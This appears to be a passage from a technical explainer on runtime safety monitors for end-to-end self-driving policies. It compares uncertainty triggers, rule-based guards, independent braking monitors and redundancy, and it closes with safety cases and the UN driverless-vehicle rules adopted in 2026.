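The driving score hid the loss because it gives partial credit. It multiplies the share of the route completed by each penalty, and the team applied a penalty of 0.7 to cars still on the route after 180 seconds. Suppose that hitting a vehicle carries a penalty of 0.6. A car that hits two vehicles and finishes then scores 36, while one that stops for good after 90% of the route scores 63. If a monitor turns four of these double collisions into stops at 90%, it gains 108 points. If it also stops three cars at 90% that would have finished without a penalty, it loses 111. The average score hardly changes, but three more trips have failed.

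Something similar probably happened on the familiar routes, where the monitor raised the driving score by 4.2 points while success fell by 15. The comparison lists no collision counts, so it doesn't show how many crashes the monitor prevented.

### What the result says about uncertainty

The monitor computed its score from the policy's 32 best-rated candidate paths, giving equal weight to the entropy of their ratings and to how close the top two were. *AutoAgent0* calls this a heuristic for detecting failures, not a calibrated probability of failure. The score is not Bayesian, and because all the ratings come from one set of weights, it does not measure disagreement between models.

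The result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles or a good approximation to the posterior. It also depends on the monitor's response, since the monitor slowed the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 30 mph takes 36 metres at that rate, compared with 22 metres at the 4 m/s² used in the distance rule.

Stopping also reduces success with other triggers. The distance rule doesn't use uncertainty, yet it reduced success by 8 percentage points, and the speed optimiser reduced it by 15. A better uncertainty score would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but a car that can only brake would still be stuck whenever the path ahead is blocked.

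### When a warning doesn't reach the brakes

In one simulated encounter, a pedestrian was in the car's lane. The uncertainty score passed its threshold of about 0.92, but the monitor required three high readings in a row before braking. The score fell back below the threshold before the third reading, and the car hit the pedestrian. The distance rule, the speed optimiser and AutoAgent0 all avoided the collision on the same route.

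Acting on the first high reading might have saved the pedestrian but caused more false alarms, so the number of high readings required before the system acts is another setting that moves it along its trade-off curve.

A second obstacle lay between the warning and the brakes. The team let a supervisor replace the policy's path only if the replacement scored higher on this formula:

$$S = G \cdot \frac{5\,T + 5\,E + 2\,L}{12}$$

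G is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision or leaves the road. T is 1 if the path keeps a safe time gap and 0 otherwise, E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane. A car that stays stopped in its lane makes no progress and scores 7/12. A path that makes full progress but comes too close to another vehicle also scores 7/12. Stopping would replace that path only if it scored higher, so the car drives on.

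The rule is stricter for pedestrians, because a path that comes too close to one scores zero. But in another encounter, with animals crossing the road, the distance rule triggered a braking request, and the car followed the policy's path instead because it scored higher. The car later braked and still hit the animals. The comparison therefore tested each monitor together with a rule that could override it. A monitor with direct control of the brakes might have prevented more crashes and stranded more cars.

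### A threshold on the plan instead of the uncertainty

AutoAgent0 uses the same formula for its trigger. If every path from the policy scores below 0.43, the car looks for a recovery manoeuvre and brakes if it finds none. The team varied this threshold on 34 routes.

| Threshold | Collisions per route | Timeouts | Success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% | 75.0 |
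| 0.40 | 0.118 | 2 | 85.3% | 79.5 |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% | 81.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.147 | 2 | 82.4% | 76.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% | 73.3 |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% | 64.5 |

From the loosest threshold to the strictest, collisions fell from 6 to 0 and timeouts rose from 4 to 12. Success rose and then fell, as expected if mild caution helps more trips finish but too much caution keeps them from finishing.

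The formula explains the increase in timeouts. Above 0.58, the verifier rejects any path that comes too close to another vehicle or makes no progress. Above 0.83, it rejects a path for any single fault.

The threshold of 0.43 had the best success rate and driving score, but it isn't necessarily the best one for real roads. The strictest setting had two fewer collisions than 0.43 and ten more timeouts, so on these figures it is the better choice if a collision is more than five times as bad as a timeout. The counts are too small to make that ratio reliable. Collisions went from four to two to five as the threshold rose from 0.40 to 0.45, which is probably noise, and the strictest setting's record of no collisions in 34 routes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 8% of routes.

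### Rejecting plans, checking the scene and finding another way

The team also built AutoAgent0 up one part at a time on all 200 routes.

| System | Collisions per route | Success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | 66.5 |
| With rejection of bad plans | 0.095 | 60.0% | 69.1 |
| With scene checks as well | 0.050 | 74.0% | 76.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% | 80.0 |
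| Full system with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% | 81.4 |

Rejecting bad plans removed 79% of the collisions but slightly reduced success, because the car could only brake after a rejection. The scene checks compare the camera with the laser scanner and use the vision-language model to find missed or imaginary objects. They reduced collisions and increased success, since a missed pedestrian can cause a crash and an imaginary one can cause a needless stop.

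The recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4% but nearly tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Per 100 routes, that is about nine more successes and nine or ten more collisions. The full system is far better than the policy alone on both measures, but an operator concerned mainly with collisions might reasonably choose the version that only brakes.

These columns also exclude the time the vision-language model took to choose a manoeuvre, typically 4.2 seconds. The simulator paused during that time, but a real car at 30 mph would travel 56 metres. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results don't demonstrate protection during such a delay.

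### Which measures to report together

Success rate can also hide differences. AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83.4% of routes whether it used the vision-language model Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, but with GPT-6 Astra it had fewer collisions (0.125 per route instead of 0.145) and a higher driving score (82.6 instead of 80.0). A route counts as failed whether the car scratches a barrier or hits a pedestrian, and avoiding a second collision on a failed route doesn't raise the success rate.

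On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with more realistic images, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6%. But the share of driving that met limits on acceleration and turning fell from 93.4% to 76.0%. A passenger would notice the rougher ride, which neither the success rate nor the driving score includes.

Scoring a monitor image by image can make it look much cheaper than it is. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. Let S be a safety score and M a score for progress:

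$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}$$

The labels "with" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "perfect" means a system whose perception makes no mistakes. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard without the monitor.

These measures were tested in 53 CARLA runs in which a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or detected objects appeared too suddenly. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors when scored image by image, with an availability cost of 0.065. When scored by what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents, with an availability cost of 0.800.

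The losses differ so much because one false alarm ended the whole run. If each image had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, half of the runs would end within about ten of the 220 images in a full run. The 0.800 figure is pessimistic for a car that can set off again, but it is closer to what a passenger would experience.

Availability cost also helps in judging several monitors used together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied three kinds of monitor to a system that finds runways in images for landing aircraft. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Since about 20% of images caused errors, they discarded roughly three good images for every bad one they caught.

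*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how to measure both effects in a simulator: run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the failures it prevented and the interventions nobody needed. For a driving policy, a useful report would give at least these figures, separately for familiar and unfamiliar routes:

- collisions per route or per kilometre, by severity
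- routes on which the car got stuck or ran out of time
- the success rate
- the number of failed routes that the trigger rescued and the number of successful routes that it ruined

Guan and Li's test of recovery policies shows why the last pair matters. Their headline figure left out the scenarios that the edited policy ruined. The driving score is a reasonable addition to such a list but a poor replacement for it.

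### Moving the whole curve

Changing the threshold reduces either crashes or stranded cars but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to change the warning signal, the manoeuvres available after a warning, or the policy itself.

In the robot car test, replacing a single network with an ensemble raised the share of crashes averted from 65% to 75% at 80% autonomy, and from 51% to 65% at 90%. McAllister and colleagues improved most of their uncertainty signals further with a generative network that redraws an unfamiliar image as several images like those in the training data. Uncertainty rises if the redrawn images lead to different predictions, so an unknown obstacle affects it much more than a new wall colour does. For the ensemble, the gain was only about one to two percentage points, and it disappeared at 90% autonomy, the tested level closest to what a car needs.

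Better knowledge of the scene had a larger effect in AutoAgent0. Giving the full system the simulator's exact object positions raised success from 83.4% to 90.3% and reduced collisions from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. The threshold did not change, so the curve itself shifted.

Giving AESOP the larger set of manoeuvres raised its success from 48.8% to 61.3% on the same 160 routes. AutoAgent0 has fifteen manoeuvres, including reversing, changing lanes and making a three-point turn, but they help only if the car picks a suitable one. When the car chose at random, success was 73.0%, slightly below the 74.0% for braking alone, and collisions were four times as frequent. Letting the vision-language model choose raised success to 77.0%, and telling it why the verifier had rejected its earlier choices contributed most of the remaining gain.

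Recovery manoeuvres also added collisions, so part of their benefit may come from accepting more collisions in exchange for more completed trips. There is weak evidence that they also improve the trade-off itself. With the threshold at 0.60, the full system had 0.029 collisions per route and 76.5% success, both slightly better than the version that could only brake. However, the full system was tested on only 34 routes, compared with 200 for the brake-only version, and its collision rate reflects a single collision.

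Retraining a policy on the scenes that trigger a fail-safe action can help it drive better and so need fewer interventions. This is a selective form of DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct action for situations the policy itself has reached. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019) let an expert take over at uncertain moments and improved a driving policy more than other methods did with the same collection time and human effort.

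*Uncertainty-Driven Data Aggregation for Imitation Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used variational inference to train a Bayesian network to drive in CARLA. An expert took over when the network's uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above its mean, which would be about 16% of the time if the scores followed a normal distribution. The uncertainty fell after each round of retraining, so the team recalculated the threshold. The final driving score was 27.9, 32% higher than that of DARB, an earlier form of DAgger that let the learned policy drive throughout data collection.

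The paper's score is predictive entropy, which includes epistemic uncertainty as well as data uncertainty. This may be why collecting more data helped, even though the paper describes the score as a measure of data uncertainty, which more data should not reduce.

Uncertainty isn't always a good way to choose training data. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared several selection methods and found that data chosen by uncertainty did about as well as data chosen at random on many of its driving measures.

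*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) chooses scenes without measuring uncertainty. In one set of simulated drives, an expert program takes over after an infraction, and the dataset also includes the moments before the infraction, labelled with what the car should have done. In another set, the expert takes over when ordinary braking would no longer prevent a collision but some other manoeuvre still would. The table shows the results of retraining a policy called SimLingo on about 51,000 such samples mixed with its original data.

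| Benchmark in CARLA | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Success | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| Longest6 v2, with routes about ten times as long | Driving score | 22 | 45 |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar routes | Success | 55% | 63% |

The gain on Longest6 v2 is unlikely to come from excessive caution, because that benchmark penalises driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

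The timing of the takeover made a large difference. A comparison method with earlier triggers collected about three times as many samples, yet retraining left its success on Bench2Drive almost unchanged, at 67.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that early takeovers keep the policy out of the dangerous situations it needs to learn from. A trigger for collecting data in a simulator should therefore fire later than one that protects passengers.

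Human drivers can also flag scenes for retraining by taking over. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) retrained a policy on moments when drivers had taken over, and closed-loop success rose from 70.9% to 81.6%. Training the policy to copy the drivers' recorded paths raised it only to 75.3%, because people who take over in a hurry don't always drive well. In one scene, the original policy braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

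Retraining on uncertain scenes leaves out scenes in which the policy is confidently wrong. This happened with traffic lights in the 2024 CARLA study. The Bayesian network estimated uncertainty poorly there, so the method collected too few examples, and the retrained policy handled traffic lights worse than the earlier method did. The team fixed the problem by also collecting every junction, turn and pedestrian encounter, regardless of the uncertainty score.

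## Adding independent checks and making the safety case

A policy's uncertainty score comes from the same camera images, the same training data and mostly the same weights as its steering. A flaw in any of these can cause a driving mistake and also keep the score low. The chance of an unnoticed failure is

$$P(\text{unnoticed failure}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{policy fails})$$

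Retraining on uncertain scenes reduces the first factor but may increase the second. The usual remedy is an independent check, a separate system that detects danger differently and can override the policy. This check helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the policy does.

### What the check must not share with the policy

If the policy and the check use the same camera, mud on the lens affects both. If both were trained on the same recordings, they may make the same mistakes. If the check takes the policy's internal features or its list of detected objects as input, it can't react to a pedestrian the policy has missed.

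*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers can avoid much of this overlap. The framework comes from BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In a simplified example, camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) each have a separate channel, with a neural network trained on its own dataset. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels detect an obstacle that is too close. The engineers also examine the training software, since a bug there could affect all three networks.

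Using different sensors doesn't remove causes of failure outside the car. Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. The fail-safe action can also share a cause with the failure it responds to. In one of the framework's examples, a slippery road makes the car lose control of its steering, and the system responds by braking to a stop, but the slippery road also prevents the car from braking fast enough.

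### Safe distances and predicted collisions

Most independent checks follow the Simplex architecture. In this design, a high-performance controller drives, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when safety conditions are threatened (Tsai and Hariri, 2026, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*). An end-to-end policy can serve as the high-performance controller without retraining, because the check needs only the policy's output.

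The simplest condition is a safe distance. For a car with speed v behind a vehicle moving away at speed v_o, a common form is

$$d_{safe} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o} + v\delta$$

where a and a_o are the braking rates of the two vehicles and δ is the delay before the car's brakes respond. At 30 mph behind a vehicle doing 20 mph, with both braking at 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the safe distance is about 19 metres. If the vehicle ahead has already stopped, it is about 29 metres. An engineer can check every term in this rule, but the rule depends on a correct measurement of the gap and on a braking rate that the road surface allows.

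A predicted-collision monitor looks further ahead. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built one for end-to-end policies and tested it in CARLA. Argus works as follows:

1. A separate network turns the camera images into an overhead map of vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles.
2. Argus projects the car's planned motion and everyone else's motion three seconds ahead. It enlarges the predicted outlines over time to allow for error.
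3. It counts a hazard if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision isn't moving further into the future. It also looks for missed stop signals and for a car that has stalled.
4. If enough recent checks found a collision or stop-signal hazard (four of the last five in the main setting), a backup driver takes over. This driver plans a way around fixed obstacles and sets its speed with a standard car-following formula.
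5. The policy gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

Argus differs from a trigger that can only brake in how it responds to a stalled car. The table shows Argus's effect on three policies, each tested on Bench2Drive's 220 short routes and on 20 much longer ones.

| Policy | Driving score, short routes | Success, short routes | Driving score, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 → 60.2 | 14.6% → 32.7% | 0.8 → 1.6 |
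| UniAD | 44.6 → 68.6 | 14.1% → 39.6% | 0.5 → 2.1 |
| VAD | 43.3 → 67.0 | 17.3% → 39.1% | 0.4 → 1.6 |

The headline 150% increase in driving score is the average of a 54% increase on the short routes and a 247% increase on the long ones. The 54% is more meaningful, because scores on the long routes started below 1 out of 100 and no policy finished any of those routes, with or without Argus.

Argus also prevented 64% of violations, averaged over collisions, missed stop signals and stalls. On the short routes, Argus reduced collisions by 51%, but the starting rate was so high that UniAD still had 4.9 collisions per kilometre with Argus in place.

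A takeover came in the three seconds before 94.2% of violations, and 63.9% of all takeovers were necessary by that definition, giving an F3 of 0.899. As in the earlier tests of uncertainty scores, F3 is high despite many false alarms, with more than a third of takeovers unnecessary. When the team replaced the overhead map with the simulator's exact positions, 31% of takeovers were still unnecessary. Better perception would therefore remove only a few of the false alarms, and most must come from predicting motion or from the decision rule.

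Wang and colleagues also argue formally that the car stays safe if perception and the motion model are accurate. UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre when the simulator supplied exact positions. Either the motion model is often wrong or many of these collisions are of kinds the argument doesn't cover. Either way, the guarantee is little evidence of how safe the car is as a whole.

Two settings would also need to change on a real car. The overhead map takes about 365 milliseconds to compute, so four positive checks would take more than a second if run one after another. The car-following formula has a braking parameter of 20 m/s², well over twice the emergency braking allowed in the corridor monitor described below.

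### A rule-based guard on a frozen policy

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use rules to correct individual commands instead of handing control to another driver. Their guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on one control. The guard then executes the permitted command x that is closest to the policy's command x₀:

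$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

where C is the set of commands that satisfy every rule. On a scale from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, suppose the policy requests 0.4, the speed rule allows up to 0.5 and the obstacle rule allows at most −0.2. The car then brakes lightly at −0.2 and keeps the policy's steering. If the policy's command already satisfies every rule, nothing changes.

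Several of the limits are based on the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the available distance. For a car 20 metres from a stop line and braking at 4 m/s², that speed is 28 mph, so a car doing 30 mph has to brake. Logging which rule applied makes each intervention easier to explain afterwards than an uncertainty score does.

The team added the guard to TransFuser v6, a recent version of the policy family that Aich and colleagues studied, and ran it three times on Fail2Drive's paired routes in CARLA.

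| Measure | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.0 |

The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the share of routes penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points.

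The distance rule in the AutoAgent0 comparison reduced the number of completed routes, while this one increased it. The policies and settings differ, but part of the reason is probably that the new rule ignores anything outside a corridor around the planned path, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't trigger it. The corridor also narrows when the policy steers around an obstacle, which keeps the guard from blocking the manoeuvre.

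Patiño Idarraga and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. The nearest figure for Fail2Drive is a 2.5% loss on familiar routes in a combined measure of driving score and success. On Bench2Drive, the success rate fell from 99.0% with the policy alone to 94.8% with the guard, so at least four routes in every hundred failed with the guard but would have succeeded without it.

The Fail2Drive comparison is also imperfect, because the unguarded scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and the guarded scores from the team's own runs. The ten-point gain on unfamiliar routes is too large for this difference in sources to explain easily, but the one-point loss on familiar routes could be noise.

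The guard has a more basic weakness as an independent check, because it takes its object detections, overhead map and planned path from the policy's own network. Only the raw radar returns bypass that network. In one test, the policy treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard stopped the car. The team credits such stops to the radar, which detects a solid object whatever it looks like. If the network missed a fallen cyclist who reflected little radar, the guard would miss the cyclist too.

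### A braking monitor with its own sensor

Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a more independent monitor, which has its own low-mounted lidar, its own small computer and direct control of the brakes. The main driving system sends it only the planned path.

From that path, the monitor computes the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width its corners cover in a turn. It ignores every lidar return outside this corridor. Inside the corridor, it can brake if an object already blocks the way within the stopping distance, or if a tracked object's motion means the car must brake now to avoid it. Most conditions have to persist for two or three scans, at ten scans a second.

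The shape of the corridor affects whether the car stops in time. The team simulated a fixed obstacle at the outer edge of the path, at speeds up to 30 km/h and on bends as tight as six metres in radius. With the swept corridor, the car detected the obstacle and stopped every time. With a simpler four-sided region, it also detected the obstacle every time, but too late to avoid hitting it in 36.1% of trials. In recorded drives on a campus, the corridor stayed aligned with a real car's path, but the team didn't test braking on those drives.

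The team tested the braking rule separately, on 200,000 simulated encounters of each of two types.

| Encounter | Avoidable collisions with no brake command | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.05% | 4 of 18 harmless encounters |
| Someone crosses the path | 24.20% | 1.12% of harmless crossings |

The false-alarm figure for braking vehicles is unreliable because only 18 of those encounters were harmless. The figure for crossings is much more reliable because it comes from 71,497 harmless cases, but it is a rate per encounter, not per hour. If a car had 20 such near crossings a day, it would make a needless emergency stop every four or five days.

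The miss rate is the bigger problem. The monitor issued no brake command in almost a quarter of the avoidable crossing collisions. It did issue one in the rest, but not all of those crashes were avoided. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 0.75 seconds to avoid the collision, including the brake delay, so many of these commands probably only reduced the impact speed. The team accepts the misses to keep false alarms low, arguing that the main system should handle crossings it can observe in time. That is reasonable for a last resort, but it means a safety argument can't rely on the monitor to catch most of the pedestrians the policy misses.

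All these checks also cover only dangers that somebody has written down. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated vehicle faulty commands that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget. In 108 runs per method, the monitors that checked only for collisions and similar driving risks detected none of these faults. An uncertainty score might react to an unlisted danger, which is the main reason to keep one alongside the rules.

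### How a shared cause undoes redundancy

Werling and colleagues use made-up but plausible numbers to show why redundancy is attractive. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian 1,000 times in testing, and its three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid treating zero misses as zero risk, they estimate each sensor's miss rate from k misses in n encounters as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails if at least two miss. With independent misses, the probability of that is

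$$p_{fail} = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about one encounter in 91,000. Testing the whole car as a single unit would take roughly 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. By testing the sensors individually, the engineers need about a hundredth of the data.

Now suppose the misses have a shared cause. Each sensor has the same average miss rate as before, but all the misses happen in the 1% of encounters that take place in heavy rain. The miss rates in heavy rain are then 100 times higher, at about 10%, 20% and 30%, and the formula gives a failure probability of 9.8%. Multiplying this by the 1% of encounters with heavy rain gives an overall failure probability of 0.00098.

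| When the misses happen | Chance that the car fails to brake | Compared with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| In any conditions | 0.000011 | 1 |
| Only in the worst 10% of encounters | 0.00011 | 10 times |
| Only in the worst 1% of encounters | 0.00098 | 89 times |

In the last row, a vote among three sensors is hardly better than the best sensor alone, which misses 0.00100 of pedestrians. The test might not reveal this, because with a failure probability of 0.00098, there is a 38% chance that no two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters.

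If engineers suspect that rain affects the miss rates, they can test in rain and estimate the rates under those conditions. The framework includes a procedure for finding such factors by experiment. According to the framework, rain can also lengthen the braking distance, so late detections and long stops tend to occur together. Statisticians have general models of dependent failure for causes that nobody has identified, but Werling and colleagues point out that the models' parameters are hard to estimate from rare events.

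The same arithmetic is a reason not to rely on a larger ensemble, because its members usually share more causes of error than a camera, a radar and a lidar do.

### Safety cases and the rules in late 2026

A developer brings such evidence together in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley defines in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to be put on the market.

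The safety case is now central to international regulation. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules aren't in force yet, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that they should be in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Under the older treaty, from 1958, countries that apply the rules accept each other's vehicles without further controls. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that treaty, but they have endorsed the version under the other one.

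Manufacturers must run an audited safety management process, carry out credible tests and give structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also fit a data recorder, and monitor and report on performance after sale. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track and real-road tests as requirements, so the kind of evidence published so far for uncertainty triggers would not be enough.

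Three technical standards help developers build the safety argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists them as ISO 21448 (2022 edition), UL 4600 (2023 edition) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024 edition). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* still used the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 in June 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Difficulty for an end-to-end policy |
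|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough | It calls for performance targets for components, and the policy may have no separate components |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in vehicles, with a focus on data and tools | It assumes that those targets already exist |
| UL 4600 | The safety case itself, including fallback performance and transparency | It is not prescriptive, so the developer has to justify its own measures |
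| UN rules | Safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring in service | They set no single pass mark for performance |

Werling and colleagues found the two ISO documents too vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a requirement that engineers can test. BMW could fill this gap because its system has distinct sensor channels. A policy that goes straight from images to a path has nothing comparable to test, so a separate check with its own measurable error rate is even more valuable. Researchers have begun to adapt the method to such policies, for instance in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which is based on SimLingo.

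The UN working party was still revising the fallback requirements shortly before the vote. A May 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. The new wording better fits the record of stopped robotaxis, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance may reduce the risk to its passengers without minimising the risk to everyone.

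### What BMW and Waymo have described

BMW's framework describes a separate safety layer in a car that customers can drive. A "comfort channel", which combines all the sensors, normally plans the driving. Simpler checks run for each sensor separately, and the car switches to a fallback path if it violates two or more of their safety constraints. In heavy rain, a Level 3 system can slow down, ask the driver to take over or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

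In this design, the trigger is a violated distance limit rather than a driving network's uncertainty. BMW quantifies epistemic uncertainty mainly before release, as uncertainty about how often each sensor fails. The system is also not end-to-end, because neural networks track objects while other software estimates the lane and applies the safety rules. It is therefore good evidence that a carmaker can get a car with independent checks approved for slow motorway traffic, but it provides no evidence about uncertainty triggers.

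Waymo uses redundant hardware that can take over immediately after a fault, according to Wang and colleagues. A second computer protects against the failure of the first, but if both ran the same model on the same images, they would make the same driving mistakes.

### An outline safety case for an uncertainty trigger

Consider a car with an end-to-end policy, an ensemble that triggers a stop when its members disagree, and a braking monitor with its own lidar. The top claim would be that, on the roads and in the weather it is approved for, the car causes severe injuries less often than an agreed limit. It rests on these narrower claims:

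| Claim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely fails | Closed-loop simulation, compared with road tests | The simulator may have the wrong images or the wrong mix of scenarios |
| When the policy fails, the trigger usually fires in time | Failures with the time from alarm to impact | Confident errors give no warning |
| The monitor catches most of what the trigger misses | Tests on failures that had no warning | A shared cause may defeat all three systems |
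| The fail-safe action ends somewhere safe | Stops in traffic, on wet roads and near emergency scenes | Stopping can itself block or endanger others |
| False alarms do little harm | The number and location of needless stops | Harm from a single stop is too rare to measure easily |
| The claims remain true after release | Monitoring of cars in use | Each update to the policy can make old tests invalid |

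An example from BMW's framework gives a sense of the numbers. A car in a traffic jam meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane about once every 50 hours. If it doesn't react, it crashes, with a 10% chance of severe injury. To keep the rate of such injuries below one per billion hours, the car may fail in at most

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

of these encounters, or one in two million.

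Suppose the policy fails in one encounter in 1,000, the trigger misses 30% of those failures, and the monitor misses 1% of the failures the trigger misses. The combined failure rate is 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.01, or three in a million encounters, which is six times the limit. The trigger reduces the rate by a factor of about three and the monitor by a factor of 100. If the failures the trigger misses happen mostly in conditions that also affect the lidar, the monitor might miss 30% of them instead of 1%. The combined rate would then be 180 times the limit.

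False alarms need a limit as well. The strictest threshold that Grewal and colleagues tried would produce one about every 28 hours, if the fitted curve is right. At that rate, needless stops would cause less than one severe injury per billion hours only if fewer than about one stop in 36 million caused one. A graded response, in which the car first slows slightly, therefore helps the safety case as well as comfort.

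The claim about the monitor is the weakest part of the safety case. It depends on how often the monitor errs when the policy has failed and the trigger has not fired, so the monitor's error rate on ordinary tests is of little help. In this example, there are three such cases in every 10,000 encounters. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% takes about 300 such cases without a miss, which means about a million encounters, or 50 million hours of driving.

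No developer can wait for that many hours, so most of the evidence has to come from staged tests. Engineers can search simulations and road recordings for confident failures, rebuild them on a test track with the real sensors, and count how often the monitor brakes in time. These tests cover only the confident failures that the engineers managed to find. After release, developers should record every emergency stop the monitor makes while the policy's uncertainty is low, since each is either a false alarm or a failure that the uncertainty trigger missed.
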